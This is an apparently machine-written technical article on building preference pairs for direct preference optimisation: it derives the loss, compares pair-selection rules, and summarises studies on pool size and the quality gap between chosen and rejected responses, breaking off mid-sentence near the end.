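# Building preference data for direct preference optimisation from several sampled responses per prompt

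## Preference pairs and the DPO loss

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons between responses. Each training example holds a prompt and two responses, a chosen one and a rejected one. A labeller (a person, another model or an automatic check of the answer) has judged the chosen response better. Training raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov et al., 2023) introduced the method as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a separate model to score responses and then uses reinforcement learning to raise the language model's scores. Many well-known models have since used DPO or a variant of it, including Zephyr, Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 3 and Nemotron 4 340B (Lambert, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

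DPO trains on pairs of responses, but a language model can generate any number of responses to a prompt. Whoever builds the dataset therefore has to decide which models to sample from, which responses to pair and how many pairs to keep. The loss function constrains these choices in a few ways but leaves most of them open.

### Sampling a pool of candidates

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the sampling program draws one at random. The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product over its $T$ tokens:

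$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, call a model in this sense a policy. The word comes from reinforcement learning, where a policy assigns probabilities to actions; here the actions are tokens.

Because the draws are random, a second run on the same prompt usually gives a different response, and one different token early on can change the rest of the text. The temperature setting controls how much the runs vary. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) sampled their training responses at temperature 1.0, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. They tested the trained models at 0.6, which shifts probability towards the likelier tokens.

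All the responses collected for one prompt form its candidate pool. A larger pool needs no new prompts or human writers, and many processors can generate the responses in parallel because each sample is independent. Labelling can cost more, at least when people do it. The number of possible pairs grows much faster than the pool, because $n$ responses contain $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, which is six for a pool of four and 2,016 for a pool of 64. In one experiment, Rafailov and colleagues sampled four completions per prompt and used all six pairs, with a sentiment classifier as the labeller.

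The model that generates these samples has usually been through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate given responses by minimising $-\log \pi(y \mid x)$. SFT does not use rejected responses. DPO normally starts from the SFT model and measures change against a frozen copy of it, the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$.

### From preferences to a loss

The derivation in *Direct Preference Optimization* begins with a model of how preferences arise. The Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, supposes that each response has a numerical reward $r(x,y)$ and that the probability of preferring one response to another depends on the difference:

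$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma(d), \qquad d = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)$$

Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73% and a difference of 2 gives 88%. The model is an idealisation and cannot represent, for example, a labeller who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

RLHF would now fit a reward model to the comparisons and search for a policy that earns a high reward without straying far from the reference model. For each prompt, that policy maximises

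$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The second term penalises the policy $\pi$ for moving away from the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average of $\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ over responses drawn from $\pi$. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as the policy shifts probability to responses that the reference model would rarely give. The constant $\beta$ sets the strength of this penalty. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) reports that practitioners often choose a value between 0.03 and 0.1.

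This problem has an exact solution. Both terms are averages over the policy's own responses, so they fit into a single average, and dividing it by $-\beta$ turns the maximisation into a minimisation of

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \frac{1}{\beta} r(x,y)\right]$$

Now define a new distribution $\pi^*$, which multiplies each reference probability by a factor that grows with the reward:

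$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The normalising term $Z(x)$, or partition function, makes the probabilities add up to 1. With these definitions, the quantity to minimise becomes $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. The policy does not affect $Z(x)$, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the best policy is $\pi^*$. With $\beta = 0.1$, if one response's reward is 0.1 higher than another's, its odds against the other under $\pi^*$ are $e$ (about 2.7) times its odds under the reference model.

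Nobody can compute $\pi^*$ directly, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{500}$ different responses of 100 tokens. Estimating the sum from samples is also hard. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) points out that a few rare responses with very high rewards can dominate the sum, which makes the estimate noisy.

DPO avoids the sum by running the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

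$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. When both responses answer the same prompt, the term $\beta \log Z(x)$ appears in both rewards and cancels. For responses to two different prompts $x_1$ and $x_2$, the difference would still contain $\beta \log Z(x_1) - \beta \log Z(x_2)$, which is also impossible to compute. A DPO pair therefore always comes from a single candidate pool. A loss on single responses has no second reward to cancel the term, so the term must be learned explicitly, as Richemond and colleagues (2024) note in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*.

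What remains after the cancellation is the implicit reward, with the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of the ideal one:

$$\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

A positive value means that training has made the response more likely than it was under the reference model, and a negative value that it has become less likely. Substituting the implicit reward into the Bradley-Terry model gives the probability that the policy assigns to the recorded preference. The DPO loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over the dataset. For one pair, with chosen response $y_c$ and rejected response $y_r$, it is

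$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_c) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_r)\big)$$

DPO fits a reward to the comparisons, in a form that gives the policy directly. Lambert warns against the common belief that it uses no reward. Fitting the comparisons does not guarantee that this reward will accurately score new responses. There are also losses for more than two responses, including one that Rafailov and colleagues derive for complete rankings.

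Because of this cancellation, the loss carries no information about absolute quality. Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding any function of the prompt to the reward changes neither the preference probabilities nor the optimal policy. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (2025) points out that, in training, shifting all the scores for one prompt by the same amount leaves a pairwise loss unchanged, whereas losses on single responses also affect the overall level of the scores. When building a dataset, this means that the DPO loss treats a pair of wrong answers, one a little less wrong, the same way as a pair of good ones.

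### The gradient, and one pair in numbers

Training changes the parameters $\theta$ in the direction that lowers the loss, against the gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\, \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_r) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_c)\big)\Big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)\Big]$$

The term in brackets sets the direction of the update, which raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The sigmoid in front is a weight between 0 and 1. It is close to 1 when the implicit rewards rank the pair wrongly by a wide margin, and close to 0 when they rank it correctly by a wide margin. When Rafailov and colleagues tried a version without this weight, the model's text degenerated.

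In this example, the reference model gives the chosen response a log-probability of −120 and the shorter, rejected response −90, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The table shows the pair at the start of training and in three possible later states.

| State | Log-probability, chosen | Log-probability, rejected | Implicit reward, chosen | Implicit reward, rejected | Loss | Gradient weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
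| Start of training | −120 | −90 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| Chosen up, rejected down | −115 | −105 | +0.5 | −1.5 | 0.127 | 0.119 |
| Both down | −130 | −120 | −1.0 | −3.0 | 0.127 | 0.119 |
| Chosen down, rejected up | −125 | −85 | −0.5 | +0.5 | 1.313 | 0.731 |

At the start of training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so every log-ratio is 0. Every pair therefore has a loss of $-\log \tfrac{1}{2}$, or about 0.693, and a weight of one half, however clear or doubtful the preference. The loss uses only the labeller's ranking of the two responses, so a pair that a reward model scored 9 and 2 starts with the same weight as a pair it scored 6 and 5. The weights differ later in training, but they depend on the policy's implicit rewards, not on the labeller's scores.

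In the second row, training has moved both responses in the intended direction. The chosen response has gained 5 in log-probability and the rejected response has lost 15. The difference in implicit reward is 2, and the pair's gradient weight is now less than a quarter of its initial value. Yet the rejected response is still about 22,000 times as probable as the chosen one ($e^{10}$), because it started out much more probable. The loss measures change from the reference model, so a low loss does not mean that the policy would generate the chosen response more often than the rejected one.

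The "both down" row has the same loss, although the chosen response has become 22,000 times less likely since the start. Only the difference between the two implicit rewards enters the loss, and the rejected response has become less likely by an even larger factor. This also happens in real training runs. Lambert calls it preference displacement and reports a suspicion that the lost probability goes to responses that are not in the data, but says the practical effect is not well understood.

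The DPO loss needs only four numbers per pair: the log-probability of each response under the policy and under the reference model. The reference model never changes, so a program can compute its two numbers for every pair in advance, which, according to Lambert, halves peak memory.

### When the data are made, and who writes them

Offline training uses a dataset fixed before training begins, while online training samples and labels new responses as it proceeds. Responses are on-policy if the model being trained wrote them and off-policy if something else did. Discussions of DPO data often treat these two distinctions as one, probably because they tend to coincide in reinforcement learning, where the current model generates its own data during training. Zhao and colleagues distinguish them in their survey.

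They also define on-policy strictly, as sampled from the current policy, so responses saved from an earlier version of the model count as off-policy. Pan and colleagues also count responses from recent checkpoints as on-policy, and describe generating a batch of on-policy data before training starts. This looser usage is more practical for DPO datasets. A response is then on-policy if it was sampled from the current or starting version of the model being trained, and off-policy otherwise.

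On this definition, a fixed dataset can be entirely on-policy. For example, the original recipe of Rafailov and colleagues is to sample two responses to each prompt from the reference model, have people label them, and train on the result. More recently, *OffSeeker* (2026), which presents a system for research tasks that require many steps, sampled several attempts at each task from the SFT model, scored them, and built about 21,000 pairs from them before DPO training began. A fixed dataset can also consist of responses by other models, or combine both kinds of response within a pair. The chosen response might come from a stronger model and the rejected one from the model in training.

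DPO permits all of this because the loss needs only the probabilities of the two responses, whoever wrote them. However, responses sampled from the starting model become dated, because the policy moves further from that model as training proceeds. Lanchantin and colleagues treat this as a matter of degree, set by the number of training steps $s$ between refreshes of the generator (the model that writes the responses). Fully online training has $s = 1$, so every response comes from the latest parameters. Offline training has $s = \infty$, because the generator stays at the starting model throughout. Their intermediate runs used 5, 10 and 100. Iterative DPO applies the same idea more coarsely, by training on a whole dataset, sampling a new one from the resulting model and repeating.

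None of these arrangements needs a reward model to compute DPO's updates, but one may well have produced the labels. Lanchantin and colleagues used a reward model with 8 billion parameters to pick the best and worst responses to everyday requests. For mathematics, they used a program that compared each final answer with a known solution. Lambert observes that a strong language model did the judging in most of the popular preference datasets. If that judge prefers long answers, or answers in its own style, the preference would reach the trained model through the pairs.

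## Choosing one pair from many sampled responses

After scoring the responses in a candidate pool, dataset builders still have to choose which ones to pair for training. A pool of eight responses has 28 possible pairs, and builders mostly use a few fixed rules to choose among them. In the definitions below, the pool holds $n$ responses $y_1, \dots, y_n$ with scores $r_1, \dots, r_n$.

### Five selection rules

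The best-against-worst rule takes the highest-scoring response as chosen and the lowest-scoring one as rejected, which gives one pair per prompt. *Modeling Attributional Style at Scale* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used this rule to train models to reword people's explanations of bad events in less self-blaming terms. Candidates were scored from 1 to 5, and a pair was dropped if its scores differed by less than 0.5 or if the two texts were nearly identical.

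Best against random keeps the same chosen response but draws the rejected one at random from the other $n-1$.

A margin rule keeps every pair whose scores are far enough apart, so a prompt can yield many pairs or none. Khaki, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RS-DPO*, go through all the combinations and keep $y_i$ as chosen and $y_j$ as rejected whenever

$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{r_i - r_j}{\tau}\right) > \eta, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad r_i - r_j > \tau \log\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$$

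Here $\eta$ is a threshold between 0.5 and 1, and $\tau$ is a scaling constant unrelated to the sampling temperature. With $\tau = 1$ and $\eta = 0.85$, the scores must differ by more than 1.73. *Ada-RS* (2026), a method for training models to reason at length only when it helps, also accepts or discards candidate pairs according to their rewards.

Pairing a correct response with an incorrect one suits tasks where a program can check the answer. For mathematics, *HS-STAR* (Xiong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses a reward model to rank the correct and incorrect responses separately. The top $k$ responses from each group then form $k$ pairs, where $k$ is the size of the smaller group, and no response appears in more than one pair. A problem that the model always solves or never solves gives no pairs.

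*OffSeeker* pairs each of the two highest-scoring responses with each of the two lowest-scoring ones, which makes four pairs, and keeps those in which the chosen response scores strictly higher than the rejected one.

To see how the rules differ, take an invented pool of eight answers to a mathematics problem, with these reward-model scores:

| A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
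| 3.0 | 2.6 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | −6.0 |

Response H is an outlier, perhaps because it broke off or became repetitive. Suppose also that an answer checker marks the final answers of A, G and H wrong. The rules then give the following pairs.

| Rule | Pairs (chosen over rejected) | Pairs that reject H |
|---|---|---|
| Best against worst | A over H | 1 of 1 |
| Best against random | A over one of B to H | 1 in 7 chance |
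| Margin above 1.73 | A over E, F, G; B over F, G; C over G; each of A to G over H | 7 of 13 |
| Correct against incorrect, in rank order | B over A; C over G; D over H | 1 of 3 |
| Top two against bottom two | A over G, H; B over G, H | 2 of 4 |

Pairing best against worst teaches the model to avoid only the outlier, H. The margin rule gives more variety, but over half of its pairs reject H. One of those pairs chooses G, the second-worst response, over H, while three other pairs reject G. Correct against incorrect is the only rule here that does not reward A, the wrong answer that the reward model scored highest. Changing H's score from −6 to −60 would not change the table, so the training would stay the same.

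### How UltraFeedback became a set of pairs

Much of the research on DPO uses *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023), a dataset that began with four responses per prompt. It has 63,967 prompts, each answered by four models drawn at random from a pool of 17. The pool ranged from GPT-4 to much weaker models such as Alpaca-7B, and included several sizes of model from the same family so that a writing style would not always go with high or low quality. With all four responses in view, GPT-4 scored each one from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. In a separate step, it wrote a critique of each response and gave it an overall rating.

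DPO trains on pairs of responses, so in *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) selected one pair from the four scored responses to each prompt. They used the response with the highest mean score as the chosen response and picked the rejected response at random from the other three. They did this instead of always rejecting the lowest-scoring response to make the pairs more diverse and the training task harder.

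This reduction leaves out most of what Cui and colleagues collected. It drops two of the four responses to each prompt. The full dataset contains 340,025 comparisons, about 5.3 per prompt, so keeping one pair per prompt retains 19% of them. The lowest-scoring response, which might show most clearly what to avoid, is in the pair only about a third of the time. The reduction also discards the size of the difference between the two scores.

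The mean also hides disagreement between the four scores. If one response is more helpful and another more honest, a single label can favour only one of them. *Helpful or Safe?* makes this point about helpfulness and safety, where a single label settles a question of values on which reasonable people could differ.

The choice of score also matters. Argilla, a company that makes data-labelling tools, examined the pairs released for Zephyr and found responses rated 10, the highest possible rating, despite very negative written critiques. It traced the problem to about 2,000 examples and used the separate scores instead of the overall ratings. Results from Cui and colleagues also favour the separate scores. A reward model trained on them agreed with human preferences on 65.2% of comparisons in WebGPT, a question-answering dataset, against 62.0% for one trained on the overall ratings. On three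 other datasets the two models were nearly level.

The collection *preference datasets for dpo* lists two other reductions of the same data. One ranks responses by the average of the four scores, and the other keeps every rejected response for each chosen one.

### A comparison of three rules

Khaki and colleagues compared three selection rules (best against random, best against worst, and the margin rule) on the same pools of responses. They started from a supervised fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and sampled 16 responses to each of 10,300 prompts from a dataset of conversations about helpfulness. A 6.9-billion-parameter reward model scored the responses. GPT-4 graded the trained models' MT-Bench answers from 1 to 10 and compared their answers to 300 AlpacaEval questions with an older model's.

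| Rule | Training pairs | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | – | 5.12 | 60.2% |
| Best against random | 10,300 | 5.07 | 70.0% |
| Best against worst | 10,300 | 5.34 | 72.5% |
| Margin above 2.20 | 12,795 | 5.44 | 73.8% |
| Margin above 1.73 | 32,640 | 5.49 | 74.2% |
| Margin above 1.39 | 63,938 | 5.36 | 79.7% |

Khaki and colleagues conclude that the margin rule is consistently better. However, the win rates have standard errors of 2.3 to 2.8 percentage points, so most of the differences between neighbouring rows could be chance. In another experiment, they varied $\tau$ while holding $\eta$ at 0.85. With $\tau = 0.8$, the required margin is 1.39, the same as in the last row, so the two runs used almost the same data (63,796 pairs against 63,938). Their win rates still differed, at 77.3% and 79.7%, which gives a further idea of the noise.

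Results on a second set of prompts, from WebGPT, were mixed. With the same reward model, loosening the margin from 1.73 to 1.39 lowered the win rate from 74.9% to 67.6%. With a weaker reward model, loosening it made almost no difference, and on both tests the strictest margin did slightly worse than pairing the best response with the worst. Pairing the best response with a random one matched best against worst on AlpacaEval but did worse on MT-Bench. Khaki and colleagues suggest that random pairing is weaker because the randomly chosen rejected response is sometimes a good one.

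The effect of a given margin also depends on the reward model. On the WebGPT prompts, a margin of 1.73 selected 33,755 pairs with the stronger reward model and 11,458 with the weaker one, whose scores clustered more tightly around the mean. Within a dataset, prompts with widely spread scores supply most of the pairs, and prompts with similar responses may supply none. When Khaki and colleagues cut their data back to the original number of prompts, the margin rule still led on MT-Bench, so its advantage was not only due to the extra pairs.

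### Larger pools and the worst response

The best of 200 sampled responses will usually beat the best of 16. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, tested whether choosing from more responses also produces a better model. They used four models: Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, each in a version they had fine-tuned themselves and in the publicly released Instruct version. They sampled between 5 and 200 responses to each UltraFeedback prompt, scored them with the reward model ArmoRM and trained on the highest-scoring response against the lowest. Their main measure was the win rate on AlpacaEval 2's 805 questions, length-controlled to correct for the judge's preference for long answers.

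More samples did not help. The scores of the fine-tuned Llama model went up and down without a trend, and those of Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell. The fine-tuned Mistral model behaved similarly, while Mistral-7B-Instruct improved slightly before it declined.

To find out which response in the pair caused the problem, Xiao and colleagues picked seven responses from each pool of 200. They took the lowest-scoring response, the highest-scoring response, and those with scores closest to $\mu - 2\sigma$, $\mu - \sigma$, $\mu$, $\mu + \sigma$ and $\mu + 2\sigma$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores for that prompt ($\sigma$ is not the sigmoid function here). They paired the seven in all 21 possible ways, always using the higher-scoring response as the chosen one. They then trained each of the four models on each pairing, which gave 84 trained models.

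Pairing $\mu + 2\sigma$ with $\mu - 2\sigma$ gave the best results in most cases. With this pairing, Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached a length-controlled win rate of 48.18%, compared with 45.23% for the usual pairing of the best and worst of five samples. A narrower pairing, $\mu + 2\sigma$ with $\mu + \sigma$, gave 34.63%, still well above the model's 23.75% before this training. None of the 84 trained models was worse than its starting point.

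Some of the 3-point lead may be luck, because the best of 21 noisy results tends to look better than it is. With 805 questions, a plain win rate near 50% has a standard error of up to 1.8 points. But a second experiment, with 400 samples per prompt, found the same pattern and a larger effect. These are the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct when the chosen response was the best of all 400:

| Rejected response | Length-controlled win rate |
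|---|---|
| Lowest of 400 | 42.01% |
| $\mu - 2\sigma$ | 49.09% |
| $\mu - \sigma$ | 48.27% |
| $\mu$ | 48.21% |
| $\mu + \sigma$ | 42.32% |
| $\mu + 2\sigma$ | 28.42% |

It makes little difference whether the rejected response scores at the mean, two standard deviations below it, or somewhere in between. Rejecting the lowest-scoring response lowers performance by 7 points, and rejecting one that is nearly as good as the chosen response lowers it even more. The next section covers this quality gap.

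Based on this, Xiao and colleagues chose the best of all $n$ samples and rejected the worst of five random ones. As $n$ rises from 5 to 200, the chosen response improves while the rejected one stays at the same level on average. All four models improved, apart from a slight drop for Llama-3-8B-Instruct between 100 and 200 samples. With a different reward model, Skywork, the gains eventually levelled off.

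The gain over other published results is smaller. The paper that introduced SimPO, a variant of DPO, had reported 48.2% for ordinary DPO on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with only five samples per prompt. Xiao and colleagues obtained 49.1% from 400 samples, which is less than a percentage point higher.

### How far out the extremes lie

Some statistics of sampled scores help to explain these results. If the scores for a prompt follow a normal distribution, the expected distance of the best of $n$ samples above the mean, in standard deviations, is

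$$e_n = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z \; n\,\varphi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{n-1}\, dz$$

where $\varphi$ is the density of the standard normal distribution and $\Phi(z)$ is the probability of a value below $z$. The best sample lies at $z$ if one of the $n$ samples falls there and the other $n-1$ fall below. By symmetry, the worst sample lies $e_n$ below the mean on average. The table sets these distances beside the win rates that Xiao and colleagues measured for Llama-3-8B-Instruct with best against worst.

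| Samples $n$ | Expected distance of best and worst from the mean | Expected gap between them | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.13 | 31.86% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.33 | 45.23% |
| 20 | 1.87 | 3.73 | 46.88% |
| 60 | 2.32 | 4.64 | 42.98% |
| 200 | 2.75 | 5.49 | 43.11% |
| 400 | 2.97 | 5.94 | 42.01% |

Performance peaks at 20 samples, where the worst response lies just under two standard deviations below the mean. That agrees with the experiment on reward positions. With more samples, the best response keeps improving, but the worst keeps getting worse, and this seems to hurt performance more than the improvement helps.

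If scores are normally distributed, about 2.3% lie more than two standard deviations below the mean, which is four or five responses in a pool of 200. The response at $\mu - 2\sigma$ is therefore roughly the fifth worst, and using it instead of the worst improved results by about 5 points. This may be because the lowest-scoring responses often fail in some obvious way, such as being garbled or unfinished. A model that already avoids such failures most of the time has little to learn from them about writing a better ordinary answer.

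The worst of five samples is on average well above $\mu - 2\sigma$, although Xiao and colleagues describe it as an effective proxy for that value. If the samples are normally distributed, the worst of five lies on average 1.16 standard deviations below the mean, and it lies more than 2 below only 11% of the time. Reaching 2 on average would take about 27 samples. For any distribution, the expected minimum of $n$ independent samples is at most $(n-1)/\sqrt{2n-1}$ standard deviations below the mean, which is 1.33 for five samples.

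The recipe probably works because the worst of five responses usually falls about one standard deviation below the mean, and a response there did almost as well as one two standard deviations below (48.27% against 49.09%). The recipe also rarely picks the worst response in a large pool, since five random draws from 200 include any particular response only 2.5% of the time.

Small pools don't offer this protection. In the invented pool of eight, a random draw of five responses has a 5 in 8 chance of including the outlier H. Choosing the response closest to $\mu - 2\sigma$ is no safer, because H itself lowers the mean to 0.71 and raises the standard deviation to 2.67. This puts the target at −4.6, and H is the closest response to it.

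Xiao and colleagues also tested rejecting the response closest to $\mu - 3\sigma$ or $\mu - 4\sigma$, which gave 44.10% and 43.61%, about the same as rejecting the lowest. This test has a similar limitation, because if the lowest of 200 responses typically lies at $\mu - 2.75\sigma$, it will usually also be the response closest to either target.

### Why the lowest training loss did not give the best model

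Xiao and colleagues kept the best response as chosen and varied the rejected one. Of the six pairings they tracked, best against worst reached the lowest training loss but did not produce the best model. When the rejected response was the one at $\mu + 2\sigma$, the loss barely fell.

This is partly because the losses come from different datasets. A low DPO loss means the policy has learned to separate the pairs it trained on. Separating a good answer from the worst of 200 responses is easy, so the loss falls quickly even if the policy's ordinary answers haven't improved.

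Xiao and colleagues suspect overfitting and offer a mathematical argument for it. They approximate the distance of the extremes from the mean as $\sqrt{2 \log n}$, so the gap between best and worst grows with $n$. They then put this gap into the log-sigmoid term of the loss and conclude that the term saturates, leaving little to learn from. The approximation is loose (it gives 1.79 for five samples, where the true value is 1.16). A more serious problem is that their gap is between reward-model scores, whereas the DPO loss contains implicit rewards, which start at zero for every pair. Saturation can only come later, if the pair is easy for the policy to separate. This may well happen, but the reward-model scores do not directly cause it.

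Mohammad Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues raised a more general objection to DPO in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (2024). It concerns labels that never vary. Suppose many people compare the same two responses and a share $p$ of them prefer $y_c$. Writing $\Delta$ for the difference in implicit reward and $\sigma$ again for the sigmoid function, the average loss is

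$$-p \log \sigma(\Delta) - (1-p) \log \sigma(-\Delta)$$

which is smallest when $\sigma(\Delta) = p$, or $\Delta = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$. If 80% prefer $y_c$, the best difference is 1.39. With $\beta = 0.1$, this means a difference of 13.9 between the two log-ratios of policy to reference probability, and training has no reason to go further. If everyone prefers $y_c$, then $p = 1$ and no finite difference is large enough. The loss can always fall a little more if the policy pushes the log-ratios further apart, and this is true for every value of $\beta$. The constant that should hold the policy close to the reference model no longer sets a stopping point.

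In a dataset built from reward-model scores, each pair has a single label, which always favours the higher-scoring response. A score difference of 0.1 corresponds to a 52.5% preference under the Bradley-Terry model, but the pair gets the same kind of label as one with a much larger difference. Azar and colleagues proposed replacing DPO's loss with a squared loss that pulls the difference between the two responses' log-ratios towards a fixed, finite target.

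This objection cannot by itself explain why best against worst did poorly, because the labels were equally rigid in all 21 pairings. But it does suggest a possible cause. With no finite stopping point, training can push the responses in the easiest pairs furthest apart in the time available, and best against worst supplies the easiest pairs. It is unclear how far apart they moved in these experiments, since Xiao and colleagues trained for only one pass through the data. Measuring the loss on held-out pairs, or the policy's distance from the reference model, would help settle whether overfitting was the cause.

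### Choosing the prompts as well

All these rules treat every prompt alike. In *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization*, Xiao, Kim and colleagues (October 2025) asked whether some prompts are worth leaving out. They sampled ten responses to each UltraFeedback prompt and classed a prompt as difficult if its responses had a low average reward-model score. They then trained two models, the supervised fine-tuned version of Tülu 3 8B and Mistral-7B-Instruct, on the best and worst of five samples.

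The most difficult quarter of the prompts was the least useful. Training Tülu on it gave a length-controlled win rate of 24.2%, against an average of 29.5% for random selections of the same size from the other three quarters. Removing the difficult quarter from the full set slightly improved both models. The best results came from the easiest 30% of prompts, which gave Tülu a win rate of 38.9%, compared with 34.4% for all the prompts and 33.5% for a random 30%. The AlpacaEval 2 score peaked at 30%, so a separate benchmark, Arena-Hard, is a fairer check. Its gains over the full set were smaller, at 1.3 points for Tülu and 1.9 for Mistral.

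Attempts to make the difficult prompts useful failed. Ordering the training prompts from easy to difficult did not help, nor did picking the chosen response from 20 samples instead of five. Taking chosen responses from the much larger Llama-3-70B-Instruct made no difference in one run and lowered the result to 26.1% in another. In this later study, Xiao and colleagues conclude that the model's own ability is the limiting factor. A stronger model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, did almost as well after training on difficult prompts (34.3%) as on easier ones (34.8%), which fits that view.

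A low average score might reflect a prompt's topic rather than the model's difficulty with it, because training a reward model only on comparisons does not fix the overall level of its scores for each prompt. Still, two reward models trained with different methods ranked the prompts similarly (a correlation of 0.72), and GPT-4o's difficulty labels agreed with the averages in more than 85% of the cases tested.

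In mathematics, prompts of intermediate difficulty work better than the easiest or hardest ones. Xiong and colleagues measured how often Qwen2.5-3B solved each problem in 100 attempts, then trained on different groups of problems with eight samples per problem. Training only on problems with a success rate above 87.5%, or only on those below 12.5%, gave clearly worse results than training on all of them. Training on the problems in between beat the full set by only 0.2 points, but did better still when those problems received the whole sampling budget.

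The selection rule accounts for at least part of this difference. Pairing the best response with the worst gives one pair for almost any prompt, however easy. Pairing correct responses with incorrect ones works only when the samples include both. With eight samples, this second rule yields an average of 2.9 pairs for a problem the model solves half the time and 0.4 for one it solves 95% of the time.

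## How good the chosen response must be, and how much better than the rejected one

Sampling more responses and pairing the best with the worst improves the chosen response and also widens the quality gap between it and the rejected one. It matters which of these changes improves the trained model, because better chosen responses require a stronger generator or more samples, while worse rejected responses take almost no extra effort to produce.

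Two studies from 2025 appear to conflict. Pan and colleagues argue that the quality of the chosen responses matters most and limits how good the trained model can become. Geng, Ivison and colleagues, in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, argue that the quality gap between the chosen and rejected responses can be enough, so a model can learn from pairs in which neither response is better than what it already writes. Both groups used the SFT version of Tülu 3 8B as their main starting model, which makes their results easier to compare.

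### The policy that minimises the loss

Pan and colleagues first ask which policy would minimise the DPO loss on a given dataset. For one prompt, let $\pi_c$ be the distribution of the chosen responses and $\pi_r$ that of the rejected ones, and suppose that each pair combines independent draws from the two. The best policy is then

$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x) \left(\frac{\pi_c(y \mid x)}{\pi_r(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

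They prove this by differentiating the loss, but there is a shorter route from the earlier result that the best difference in implicit reward is $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the share of comparisons that the first response wins. With independent draws, response $a$ is chosen over $b$ with probability $\pi_c(a)\,\pi_r(b)$, and $b$ over $a$ with probability $\pi_c(b)\,\pi_r(a)$. The best difference is therefore

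$$\log\frac{\pi_c(a)\,\pi_r(b)}{\pi_c(b)\,\pi_r(a)} = \log\frac{\pi_c(a)}{\pi_r(a)} - \log\frac{\pi_c(b)}{\pi_r(b)}$$

Each response's implicit reward is thus $\log(\pi_c/\pi_r)$ plus a constant, and solving for the policy gives the formula. The derivation does not use the Bradley-Terry model, which is useful because real preference data may violate that model (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026, *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*).

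The independence assumption fails when a labeller sorts each pair by score. It fits better when one model writes every chosen response, another writes every rejected one, and nobody checks the individual pairs. The formula also assumes unlimited data and a policy that can represent any distribution.

Pan and colleagues conclude from the formula that the chosen responses limit what DPO can achieve. If $\beta = 1$ and the rejected responses come from the reference model, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ cancels and the best policy is exactly $\pi_c$, the distribution of chosen responses. They think the rejected responses matter less, because two rejected distributions that differ only where $\pi_c$ is small can lead to much the same policy.

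A second theorem covers a different arrangement, in which the chosen responses stay fixed and the current policy writes a fresh rejected response at every step. For small $\beta$, the gradient of the DPO loss is then approximately

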